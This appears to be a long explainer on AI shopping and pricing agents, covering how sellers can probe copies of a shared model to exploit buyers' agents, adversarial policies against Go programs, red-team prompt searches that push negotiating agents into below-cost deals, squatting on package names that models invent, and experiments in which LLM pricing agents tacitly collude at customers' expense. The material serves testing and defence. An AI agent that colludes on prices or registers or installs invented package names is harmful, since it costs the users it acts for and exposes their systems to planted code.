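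The seller can't run this search on a customer's agent, because the first accepted offer ends the negotiation with a sale. It can run the search on fresh copies of the model instead. A practice sale costs almost nothing, and it doesn't affect the next answer because a fresh copy has no memory of earlier offers. Opponents can find some weaknesses without practicing in private. In the two-road experiment, people learned to take the road that agents avoided just by playing alongside them.

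### Best response and exploitability

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a known policy. Suppose an agent and an opponent each choose A or B. The agent earns $20 if the choices match and $10 if they differ, and the opponent's payoffs are the reverse. If the agent chooses A with probability 0.7, the opponent's best response is to always choose B. The choices then match 30 percent of the time, and the agent earns $13 on average.

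An agent that chooses A half the time earns $15 on average, whatever the opponent does. No policy can guarantee more, so $15 is the minimax value of this game. Exploitability is the gap between that value and what the agent earns against a best response:

Exploitability of π = v − min_σ u(π, σ)

Here v is the minimax value, and u(π, σ) is the agent's average payoff when it follows policy π and its opponent follows σ. Exploitability is $2 for the agent that chooses A 70 percent of the time, $5 for one that always chooses A, and zero for one that splits its choices evenly.

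In large games, nobody can calculate the best response to an agent exactly, so testers train an opponent against a fixed copy of it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a standard measure and reports it for Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. Trained opponents won about 1 unit a round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. Such results are lower bounds on how much an opponent could win, because a better-trained one might win more.

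For bargaining, the minimax value is too low a standard. A buyer can guarantee itself a gain of zero by walking away, and a stubborn seller can prevent it from gaining more. By this standard, an agent that never pays more than the item is worth to its user has zero exploitability, however badly it bargains. A builder should also compare the agent's gains against a trained opponent with its gains against an ordinary one.

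### Why a shared model makes the study pay

Suppose the seller spends $50,000 studying the model and finds a tactic that earns an extra 50 cents from each agent. The seller recovers the $50,000 after using the tactic on 100,000 agents (50,000 / 0.50). With a million agents, the tactic earns $500,000, while each user loses an amount too small to notice.

If those million agents ran on 100 unrelated models, with 10,000 agents on each, studying one model would bring in only $5,000, so no seller would pay $50,000 to do it. A shared model makes the tactic profitable because the seller pays for one study and can use the result on every agent. If each agent makes ten such purchases, 10,000 agents are enough to cover the cost of the study.

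### What raises the cost of learning

Random errors in the answers slow the search, but the seller can overcome them at little cost by repeating each question. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, so that a copy accepts a price above the usual limit or refuses one below it. All eight answers are then correct only 43 percent of the time. If the seller asks each question five times and follows the majority, the search takes 40 queries and succeeds 93 percent of the time. If four answers in ten are wrong, the seller needs about 1,100 queries to succeed as often, which would cost $11 at one cent each.

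Private context protects agents better. If each agent's limit depends on its user's budget, the seller can't learn that limit by practicing on the bare model and has to discover it separately in every negotiation. But the seller can still learn from practice how the model's offers depend on the budget. Suppose the seller has learned that an agent opens at $2,000 and then raises its offer each round by a tenth of the difference between $2,000 and its budget. If the agent's next offer is $2,200, the seller can work out that the difference is $2,000 and the budget is $4,000.

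Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, tested this kind of inference on 3,000 simulated negotiations in which buyers had budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Programs trained on earlier negotiations guessed the buyer's budget to within about $300 in 82 to 83 percent of cases, while always guessing the average would have succeeded in about 10 percent. The simulated buyers followed a formula like the one above, so their budgets were probably easier to infer from their offers than a language model's would be.

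A new model version can make the study worthless. If the tactic earns 50 cents on each of 20,000 deals a month, the seller needs five months to recover $50,000, and loses money if an update removes the weakness after three. But some weaknesses survive updates, and repeating the study costs less because the seller can rerun the same queries automatically.

Learning from live customers is much harder than practising in private. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, had 11 models sell to 24 simulated customers with hidden preferences, half of whom changed what they wanted partway through. The best model earned less than a third of what a seller with full knowledge could have earned. After the change, two of the models that had been learning fastest lost an average of 19 percentage points in win rate and did not recover. These sellers saw only who won each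 auction and with what offer, whereas a seller that can query the buyers' own model can repeat a situation as often as it likes.

### Predictable choices in simple games

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a matching game like the one above. In some versions, the player who wanted to match could win up to eight times the base prize by matching on an option called Top. In equilibrium, this player should still choose Top only half the time, because the opponent can exploit any stronger preference. But when the models reasoned before answering and the largest prize was on offer, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. People behaved similarly in an earlier study.

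To measure how much an opponent could gain, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, using one half to pick the opponent's best fixed action and the other to measure what that action earned. For the three commercial models, each half contained only five replies per prompt.

| Model | Opponent's gain, no random numbers | Opponent's gain, random numbers available |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56% | 14% |
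| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16% | 7% |

*Opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff, from Foster.*

The right-hand column comes from runs in which the models could request random numbers. For Haiku and Luna, the remaining gain was not distinguishable from zero. But Gemma requested a number in only 7 percent of decisions when the prizes were unequal. In the samples of its reasoning that Foster read, Gemma worked out the correct probabilities and then just picked one option. When Foster told the models which probabilities to use, all six used the random numbers and came close to the targets. So a builder who knows the right probabilities should have the program make the draw, so the model can't skip it.

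When the prizes were equal, the players who wanted to match nearly always chose whichever option the prompt listed first. An opponent that knows the order can exploit this, but a program that secretly shuffles the options removes the advantage without any drawback. Shuffling doesn't help when the prizes are very unequal, because the models then choose Top wherever it appears.

Foster recommends auditing how often a model chooses each option, but an agent that remembers its own choices can pass that audit and still be predictable. In a separate task without an opponent, Foster told six models to choose between two options with equal probability and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the six reached a nearly even split by switching options in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, so an opponent that always bet on a switch would be right at least 80 percent of the time. The audit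 therefore also has to check the order of the choices.

These were one-round games without real money, and the opponent in Foster's calculation knew the exact prompt. Foster leaves open whether the same habits persist in other settings and whether real opponents will learn to exploit them.

### Strong programs with large weaknesses

Research on Go gave an early warning that a program can beat the best human players and still be easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponents did not play Go well, but they won more than 97 percent of games because they had learned to lead KataGo into serious blunders.

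The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so using several models doesn't protect agents if the models share a weakness. Human experts could learn the attack and win without a computer's help. KataGo still had the weakness even after training against the attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defenses: training the program on hand-built examples of the attack, training it against a succession of new attackers, and changing the design of its neural network. Some defenses stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. A builder therefore can't test a defense by replaying the attack that prompted it.

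Unlike a Go program, which has to finish the game, a shopping agent can refuse a deal or consult its user. But Go has fixed rules and a small set of legal moves, while anyone negotiating with a language model can try any sentence.

### Tests of negotiating agents

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the one a builder needs in *Profit is the Red Team*. Two agents had to agree on how to split 100 units, and each had costs of 30, so a deal left 40 units of profit to share. The attacker was a language model with a prompt describing its strategy. A search program wrote variations of this prompt, played each against a fixed target model and kept those that earned the most. The program received no examples of attacks and no information except the profit.

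Before the search, the attacker earned an average of 20 to 22 units against each of six target models, or about half the profit. Afterward, its average ranged from 39 units against GPT-5.2 to 65 against GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model. If the attacker earns more than 40, the target has accepted less than its costs. The attacker's average was above 40 against five of the six models. GPT-OSS-120B lost an average of 25 units per game, although it could have refused to make a deal and earned zero.

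A program that refuses any deal below cost would have prevented those losses without affecting any reasonable deal, but the attacker could still have taken nearly all the profit. *Profit is the Red Team* also reports that adding short rules based on the successful attacks to the target's prompt stopped most of those attacks. Each final comparison used only 20 games from before the search and 20 from after it, but most of the gains were far too large to be due to chance.

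Attackers don't need a model as large as their target. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion parameters to play against GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters and used little reasoning. In each round, a rock-paper-scissors hand determined which player valued a set of coins more, and the players talked before dividing them. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take more than its share. One of its tactics was to claim that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. A single training run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

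Piche and colleagues also trained agents that cooperate but retaliate against greedy offers. New opponents trained against these agents could not exploit them and learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned more. The method isn't reliable yet, since two of its eight training runs produced greedy agents.

Other recent experiments show that training improves bargaining in general. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer scored 0.70 against a seller who begged for a quick deal, while GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scored 0.38. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports that a trained seller captured more profit than GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which tended to make large concessions. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, 2026), a trained seller kept its advantage with buyers whose negotiating styles it had never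 encountered, so a tactic may work even if users give their agents different instructions. But these experiments compare bargaining skill, and don't measure what an attacker gains by studying one model.

An off-the-shelf opponent may not be much of a threat. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side wanted. The agents used this information in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. A builder that tests its agents only against off-the-shelf opponents will probably underestimate the losses, because sellers can train an opponent or search for a better prompt.

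### Fast replies and invented package names

Some weaknesses are so simple that a seller can exploit them without bargaining. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

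Customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first every time in some conditions. Even in the least affected case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, agents chose the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third. A business therefore does best by replying first, perhaps at a higher price, and once it learns this it can use the same tactic on every agent built on the model.

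In the same experiments, the order of businesses in the search results hardly affected the leading models' choices. A program could therefore collect proposals for a minute and show them to the model together, which might remove most of the bias but would add a short delay. To measure how much extra the agent will pay because of the bias, a builder can have the first business raise its price until the agent starts waiting for other offers. The results may differ for newer models, and the businesses in this market did not learn from experience.

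Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and attackers can also exploit these invented names. Programmers download packages of code from public indexes, where almost anyone can register a new name. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an evaluation in which 16 models made more than a million package recommendations. Of these, 19.7 percent were for invented packages, with 205,474 different names. An attacker can query a popular model many times, note which invented names recur, and register them with harmful code. Agents that later invent the same name will install the attacker's package.

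The attacker needs invented names that the model repeats, so the number of different names is a poor measure of the danger. If a model gives one invented name in 1 of every 1,000 answers to a common question, a million such requests lead to 1,000 attempted installations. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) ran the earlier evaluation's prompts on newer models and, as its title indicates, still describes this as a threat. Checking that a package exists no longer protects agents once the attacker has registered it. Restricting agents to a list of approved packages is safer, but users must then wait for someone to approve each new one.

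### A test for builders

A builder can hire an attacker to test its agents before a seller trains one to exploit them. The attacker should have the same access as an outsider, including the public model and a customer account, but not users' private instructions. The builder should set a budget, such as $50,000, and pay the attacker a share of the attacker's gains in simulated deals. This rewards any tactic that works, including ones the builder hasn't thought of.

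The test needs deals in which the builder knows what each item is worth to the user, so that it can calculate the loss. The agent negotiates first with ordinary counterparties and then with the trained attacker, in deals involving users and products that the attacker did not practice on. The loss per deal is the agent's average result against ordinary counterparties minus its average result against the attacker.

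Detecting a small loss requires many deals. If results vary from deal to deal with a standard deviation of $5, then after 100 deals with each counterparty, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 71 cents, which is too large to detect a loss of 50 cents. With 2,200 deals each, the standard error is 15 cents. The builder can then multiply the loss per deal by the number of deals its agents make and compare the total with the attacker's budget.

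Next, the builder adds one defense at a time and lets the attacker train again. The builder also measures how much each defense hurts users who deal with honest sellers. Suppose a suitcase is worth $120 to the user and costs the seller $90. An agent can refuse any price above $110, or it can pick a new random limit between $100 and $120 for each deal.

| Agent's limit | Exploiting seller's best price | Deals that close at that price | User's average gain | User's average gain from an honest seller charging $104 |
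|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $110 | $110 | 100% | $10.00 | $16.00 |
| Random, $100 to $120 | $105 | 75% | $11.25 | $12.80 |

Randomizing reduces the exploiting seller's average profit from $20 to $11.25 and gives the user an extra $1.25. But it costs the user $3.20 with the honest seller, because the agent refuses one good offer in five. So randomizing benefits users only if more than 72 percent of their deals are with exploiting sellers. A fixed limit of $100 would work better against this exploiting seller but would lose every deal with the honest one.

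Rani measured a similar trade-off by adding random amounts to the simulated buyers' offers, mostly in the early rounds. The programs then guessed 33–40 percent of budgets correctly, down from 82–83 percent. They had trained on offers without the random amounts, so a builder should let its attacker retrain before relying on such a result. Deals fell from 97.0 to 90.4 percent of negotiations, and negotiations took 1.43 times as long. The final price rose from 89.0 to 90.8 percent of the budget, which Rani also counts as a benefit, but it means the buyer pays more.

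A hidden limit is enforced by the program and never shown to the model, so the model can't reveal it to a seller. Sellers can still learn something about the limit from which offers the agent refuses, so the test should include repeated offers from the same seller. The program may also reject a deal that the model has already discussed as if it were acceptable, which wastes an honest seller's time.

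Rate limits do little to stop an attacker from practicing privately against the model. If an app allows each account 100 queries a day, a 1,100-query search takes 11 days with one account and about a day with ten. An attacker can also call the model directly through the provider, or run its own copy if the weights are public. Limiting how many offers a seller can make to one agent is more useful, because it reduces what the seller can learn about that user's budget. But it also prevents deals that honest sellers would have closed in a later round. The builder can count these lost deals by running the same negotiations with and without the limit.

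## Pricing and negotiating when the parties use the same model

Two rival sellers whose agents run on the same model can both gain at their customers' expense. If each agent expects a price cut to start a price war, both keep their prices high without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion. A shared model could make it easier, because an agent would predict its rival's response using the same weights that produce that response. Experiments so far give this idea little support, since agents on different models also keep prices high.

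### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Suppose 100 customers each choose between two similar products or buy nothing, and each product costs its seller $1 to supply. In the logit pricing model that several of the experiments use, the first seller's sales are:

q₁ = 100 exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The competitive price, $1.47, is the one at which neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, $1.92, is what a single owner of both products would charge.

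| Prices | Units sold | Customers who buy nothing | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 and $1.47 | 47 and 47 | 6 | $22 and $22 |
| $1.92 and $1.92 | 37 and 37 | 27 | $34 and $34 |
| $1.66 and $1.92 | 62 and 22 | 16 | $41 and $20 |

*Rounded results for two sellers with 100 customers.*

When both sellers charge the monopoly price of $1.92, a seller that cuts to $1.66 gains about $7 in that period. If its rival responds with a price war in which both charge $1.47, the seller loses about $11.50 in each period of the war. If a war would last five periods and both sellers would then return to $1.92, the cut pays only if the chance of a war is below about one in eight. Two sellers that both estimate a higher chance will hold their prices, whether they are copies of the same model or different models.

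### How wording and fear of price wars raise prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in this market for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being a program.

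The experimenters compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second invited risky experiments and pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The first produced profits close to a monopolist's, with some prices even above $1.92, while the second led to an average price of $1.69. Agents with either prompt gave the right answer when asked whether undercutting a rival sells more, so they didn't need the reminder about lower prices.

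To test whether fear of price wars affected the agents' choices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to earlier periods and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised its next price by an average of 3.9 cents, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 3.8 cents. The agents also lost their other notes in both tests, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effect was small, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

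The agents' actual retaliation was weak. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent's price in the next period was about 1 cent lower with the first prompt and about a fifth of a cent lower with the second. These are averages over ordinary price changes, and a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger response. Still, the results suggest that agents can keep prices high because they expect a price war, even if their rival would hardly respond.

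Telling the agents to care less about the future should weaken this fear, because a later price war would then matter less to them. When Fish and colleagues tried this, the average price was still $1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. The problem persisted in a newer model. In February 2026, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents with high reasoning and the first prompt charged $1.79 on average and earned 43 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring.

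Buyers' agents can hold prices down in the same way. Two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in a repeated auction for an item worth the same to both. Each earned 11.5 percent of the item's value when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6 percent when it stressed that higher bids win more often.

These experiments paired copies of one model, so they can't show whether prices were high because the agents shared a model. Replacing some of the copies with a different model tests that directly.

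### Markets with several models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran this test with four sellers. The agents used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model, all with as little reasoning as possible. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05. Lee measured collusion by profit:

Collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

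The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. It can also fall below 0 if prices are so high that most customers leave, so it has to be read together with the price.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 of 20 |
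| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 of 20 |

*Averages over the last 50 of 200 periods, from Lee.*

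The index averaged 0.40 in same-model markets and 0.31 in mixed ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Which models were in a market mattered far more than whether they were all the same, and the most collusive market mixed Gemini and Claude.

Only the market with one agent of each model was clearly less collusive than the same-model average. This is the best evidence in the experiment that sameness matters, because it is the only market without two copies of any model. But it also contains GPT, which may explain its low score, since no market with GPT scored above 0.35. Among the other three models, the two-model mixtures were more collusive on average (0.66) than the same-model markets (0.58). The result for the fully mixed market is also borderline. Its p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.12 after correcting for the seven mixtures tested, although it stays just below 0.05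 in a different test.

Copies of the same model did open at the same price in every run, $3.00 for Gemini agents and $2.50 for Claude agents. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at $3.00, far above the monopoly price, and the sellers earned less than half of what they would have earned at the competitive price. A shared starting price can therefore leave both customers and sellers worse off if the agents stick to it.

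In mixed markets, the Gemini agents' high opening price tended to raise the final price, but the other sellers gained more from this than the Gemini agents did. When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents charged about 6 cents less and earned more. Once prices had settled, Gemini agents that were newly undercut lowered their own price only 22 percent of the time, so the price gap lasted.

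*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in a different kind of market. Two sellers chose how much of two products to supply, and they could collude by each specializing in one product. The experimenters scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the sellers divided the market. Same-model pairs averaged 2.98 and mixed pairs 3.22, with 45 runs of each type. Neither experiment supports the claim that prices are high mainly because rivals use the same model, though both used mostly small, fast models and only two or four sellers.

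Assad and colleagues (2024), whose work Lee cites, studied older pricing software at German gas stations. In local pairs of stations, profit margins rose when both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that margins depend on whether both rivals automate, but it doesn't show that the rivals must use the same software for margins to rise.

### One prompt tuned for both sellers

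Rivals can share a prompt as well as a model, for example if they buy the same pricing app. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested what happens when a program repeatedly revises that prompt to raise profit. Two GPT-5.2 agents competed in four simulated markets for 30 periods each. Another language model then read both sellers' records and rewrote their shared prompt. It repeated this three times. Its instructions barred it from putting specific prices in the prompt or using the prompt as a secret channel.

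The final prompt told agents to track their price relative to the rival's, avoid exact ties and stop experimenting after a few weak results. An earlier version advised raising prices when rivals' prices drifted up. Prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to its share of the monopoly profit (p = 0.03). The pattern also appeared in four new markets. But total profit didn't change significantly, and a single p-value of 0.03 from such a small experiment is weak evidence. Tian also didn't test giving each seller a prompt tuned on its own records, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of sharing.

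An app that tunes one prompt on the records of competing sellers who use it still deserves an authority's attention, because the company running the app connects the sellers and can see both sides' records. Two sellers who separately call the same public model have no such company connecting them.

### When buyer and seller run on one model

In a negotiation, a shared model affects how the two sides divide the gain. Suppose a car is worth $8,000 to its seller and $10,000 to a buyer, so any price in between benefits both. The shared model tends to open 20 percent away from its user's limit, so the seller's agent asks $9,600 and the buyer's offers $8,000. In each round, both agents give up a quarter of the remaining gap, so the gap halves and the offers converge on $8,800.

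This price is the midpoint of the two opening offers, whereas the midpoint of the two limits would be $9,000. Agents that concede at the same rate always meet halfway between their opening offers, so the user whose agent opens more aggressively gets the better price. If the buyer tells its agent to open at $7,000, the price falls to $8,300. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues likewise found that opening offers largely determined the final agreement.

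An overly aggressive opening offer can end in a stalemate. If the buyer opens at $6,000, the midpoint is $7,800, which the seller can't accept, so the seller's agent stops at $8,000. If the model concedes only after the other side has just conceded, the buyer's agent then stops just below $7,800, and the parties miss a deal worth $2,000. Two copies that each wait for the other to move first would never start negotiating.

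Different models may concede at different rates. If the seller's model gives up a tenth of the gap in each round while the buyer's still gives up a quarter, the original opening offers lead to a price of about $9,140 instead of $8,800. Using the same model on both sides removes this source of inequality, unless the model bargains differently as a buyer than as a seller.

Agents built on different models can also split the profit about evenly. In the test by Wang, Politi and colleagues, the attacker got about half the profit from other models too, until it searched for better tactics. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues showed with their small trained model that the larger model doesn't always win.

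To measure the effect of sharing a model, a tester can run four pairings: A with A, B with B, A buying from B, and B buying from A. The limits and instructions should be the same in all four. The tester then records how many possible deals close and what share of the gain the seller gets:

Seller's share = (price − seller's limit) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

At a price of $8,800, the seller's share is 40 percent. If the seller's share is high whenever A sells, A is a tough seller. If more deals fail in A–A and B–B than in either mixed pairing, using the same model on both sides is probably causing stalemates.

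### What an authority or a firm can check

A firm can test its pricing agent before using it, and an authority can run the same tests if it obtains the prompt, the settings and the price history. Both need an estimate of costs and demand, because identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Two similar sellers also charge identical prices when they compete, as they do at $1.47 in the example.

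- **Swap models.** The tester reruns the market with another model in one seat, then in several. If prices stay high, the shared model wasn't the cause.
- **Reword the prompt.** The tester keeps the goal of maximizing profit but changes the surrounding sentences, as Fish and colleagues did. They also paired agents that had different prompts. Both still charged more than the competitive price, and the agent with the prompt about undercutting charged less and earned more.
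- **Replay prices.** The tester restarts the agent from a recorded day and changes one thing, such as the rival's last price. In one version, the tester tells the agent that the rival's price is fixed for the next ten periods. If the agent now cuts its price, fear of retaliation was probably keeping it high. If it still doesn't, it may simply be bad at finding the most profitable price.

Each test needs many complete runs. Results from Lee's markets with four DeepSeek agents varied so much that, with 20 runs on each side of a comparison, a difference of less than about 0.3 in the collusion index could be chance.

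### Why an agreement is hard to find

Competition law generally prohibits collusion only when rivals have agreed to it, but these experiments produce high prices without an agreement. Each seller can choose its model alone, give it a lawful instruction and see only public prices. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who first asks the model whether it would lead him to collude. GPT-4 answered that it would not, so several merchants could act in good faith and still end up with collusive prices.

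The agents' written plans are unreliable evidence of collusion. In Lee's experiment, words such as "collude" and "collusion" appeared in 21 to 34 percent of the entries by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek agents, but in 0.1 percent of those by GPT agents, whose same-model markets had the highest prices. Looking for the seller that raised the price may also mislead an investigator, because that seller may have profited least, as Gemini did.

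Evidence of an agreement is more likely to come from people or from messages between agents. A law firm quoted by Fish and colleagues warns companies against adopting pricing software on the understanding that rivals will also use it and that it will help stabilize prices. In an Andon Labs experiment also cited by Fish and colleagues, agents that had other ways to communicate used them to collude. Such messages would leave a record.

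A marketplace can instead act on market outcomes, without proving that sellers agreed to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts with automatic warnings, fines and suspensions for sellers that appeared to divide the market. The ban lowered the average collusion score only from 3.10 to 3.02, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more under it. The penalties lowered the score to 1.82 and cut severe cases from 50 to 5.6 percent of runs.

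The penalties relied on some of the measures the experimenters used to score collusion, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid those measures. A marketplace that adopts such a system should also check what customers pay and count how often it fines sellers that specialize only because one product is cheaper for them to make.

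## Judging the buying power of a company whose agents shop for millions

When rival sellers keep their prices high, a single customer can do little except pay or go without. A company whose agents shop for millions of people could hold back all their orders until prices fall. *Algorithmic Consumers* (Gal and Elkin-Koren, 2017) suggests that buyers' software could do this when it detects a cartel. The paper also warns that the company running the software might keep the savings or use its position to shut out competitors.

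An algorithmic consumer is software that chooses and buys on a person's behalf. One of Gal and Elkin-Koren's examples is software that monitors a bag of pet food and orders more when it runs low. A shopping agent is an algorithmic consumer if it completes the purchase, but not if it only offers a shortlist.

### How delegated buying changes a market

The most direct effect is easier searching. Software can compare far more offers than a person with two hours to spare, and it can also read the contract terms. Gal and Elkin-Koren expect sellers to respond with fairer terms, which would also help people who shop for themselves.

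*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes the effort that agents save people as a fall in transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as learning prices and negotiating. The five authors, one of whom works for Amazon, expect some people to use agents to make better decisions, and others to accept similar or even worse decisions because delegating takes so little effort. People who mainly want to save effort are unlikely to check whether the agent got a good price, so the provider could keep part of the savings.

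Gal and Elkin-Koren also expected software to ignore marketing that works on people, such as attractive packaging. They were only partly right, since a product's position on the page and its endorsement tags strongly swayed the agents that Besbes and colleagues tested. Gal and Elkin-Koren did foresee that sellers would look for such weaknesses.

Software can also pool many people's orders, which hides each buyer from the seller. Gal and Elkin-Koren give the example of a seller who charges professors more than students for a law book. Suppose it is an e-book that costs nothing to copy, and a professor would pay $80 and a student $50. If the seller has to set one price, it charges $50 and the professor saves $30. But if the professor would pay $120, the seller charges $120, because that one sale brings in more than two at $50, and the student doesn't buy the book.

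Delegating shopping to an agent makes users depend on its provider. An agent's record of past purchases makes it more useful and harder to leave, and users may not notice offers that the agent never shows them. Companies that control phones, app stores or search engines can make their own assistant the default. Shahidi and colleagues add that if providers need to train their own models to succeed, the market for agents will probably be as concentrated as the market for models. Gal and Elkin-Koren are less pessimistic about the long run, because one company would find it hard to control all the data from homes, cars and appliances.

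### Similar choices, negotiated terms and paid recommendations

Agents built on the same model can concentrate their purchases on a few products without anyone having buying power. If 300,000 agents prefer the same blender, its maker gains sales, but nobody has asked it for a discount. Rival makers may cut their prices to win those agents, which is ordinary competition. The provider has buyer-side market power, meaning it can force better terms from sellers, only if it can credibly threaten to withhold purchases.

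Suppose the provider tells the blender's maker that its agents will stop buying the blender unless their users get $2.50 off. The provider is now negotiating for its users. Its agents don't need to share a model for this, because the program around each model can remove a product from the list even if the model would have picked it. Agents built on ten different models could all follow the same rule.

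The provider could instead ask the maker to pay it $2.50 per sale for recommending the blender. This costs the maker the same amount per sale, but users get no discount and may end up with a worse blender. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that users can't see whether an agent has an incentive to promote "sponsored" products. According to Digiday, OpenAI hasn't ruled out commercial placements in suggestions from dots, its always-on assistant.

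An investigator can use contracts, payments and program rules to tell these cases apart. If the provider has no deals with sellers and no rules about particular sellers, its agents are merely making similar choices. Negotiated discounts show up on users' receipts, while paid recommendations show up as payments from sellers to the provider, and the same provider can do both.

### Monopsony and countervailing power

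A monopsony is a market with a single buyer, which can lower the price by buying less. Suppose growers can supply the first box of strawberries for about $2, each further box costs 1 cent more, and households value every box at $10. If many buyers compete, the price rises to $10 and growers sell 800 boxes. A provider that buys for every household does best by ordering only 400, which lowers the price to $6 a box.

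The households then gain $1,600, but the growers' profit falls from $3,200 to $800. Together they are $800 worse off, because growers no longer supply 400 boxes that were worth more than they cost.

A strong buyer does less harm, and may do good, when the seller also has market power. In 1952, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called a buyer's ability to offset a seller's power "countervailing power." If a blender costs $20 to supply and sells for $30, a provider that gets it for $27.50 takes part of the maker's profit, but the maker still earns $7.50 on each sale. The lower price may also increase sales.

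An authority therefore can't judge buying power from a price cut alone. It also needs to know whether sellers are supplying less. Gal and Elkin-Koren note that suppliers may invest less if buyers take much of the gain from that investment, so the harm may take years to appear.

### What a threat to delist is worth

The terms a provider can get depend on what the seller would lose without a deal. Suppose a seller earns $10 on each of a million units a year and makes 30 percent of its sales through one provider's agents. If the provider delists the product, half of those buyers come to the seller directly. The loss is:

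Threat = profit per unit × units × agents' share × share of those buyers lost

This gives $10 × 1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = $1.5 million. If the provider has nothing to lose and both sides bargain equally well, they split this amount, so the seller grants terms worth $0.75 million, or $2.50 for each of the 300,000 units the agents buy.

| Buyers who come directly after delisting | Value of the threat | Terms with equal bargaining | Per unit bought by agents |
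|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.3 million | $0.15 million | $0.50 |
| 50% | $1.5 million | $0.75 million | $2.50 |
| 10% | $2.7 million | $1.35 million | $4.50 |

The profit per unit should be the price minus only the costs that the seller avoids by not making the sale, so office rent doesn't count. A seller with more customers than stock may lose nothing if it misses the sale, because it can sell the same units to someone else.

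The provider usually has something to lose too, since users may leave if their agent can't buy a popular product. If the provider would lose an amount L without a deal, splitting the total gain equally gives:

Terms = (threat − L) / 2

If L is $0.5 million, the terms fall to $0.5 million. If L is $1.5 million, the seller grants nothing, and if L is any higher, the provider has to pay the seller.

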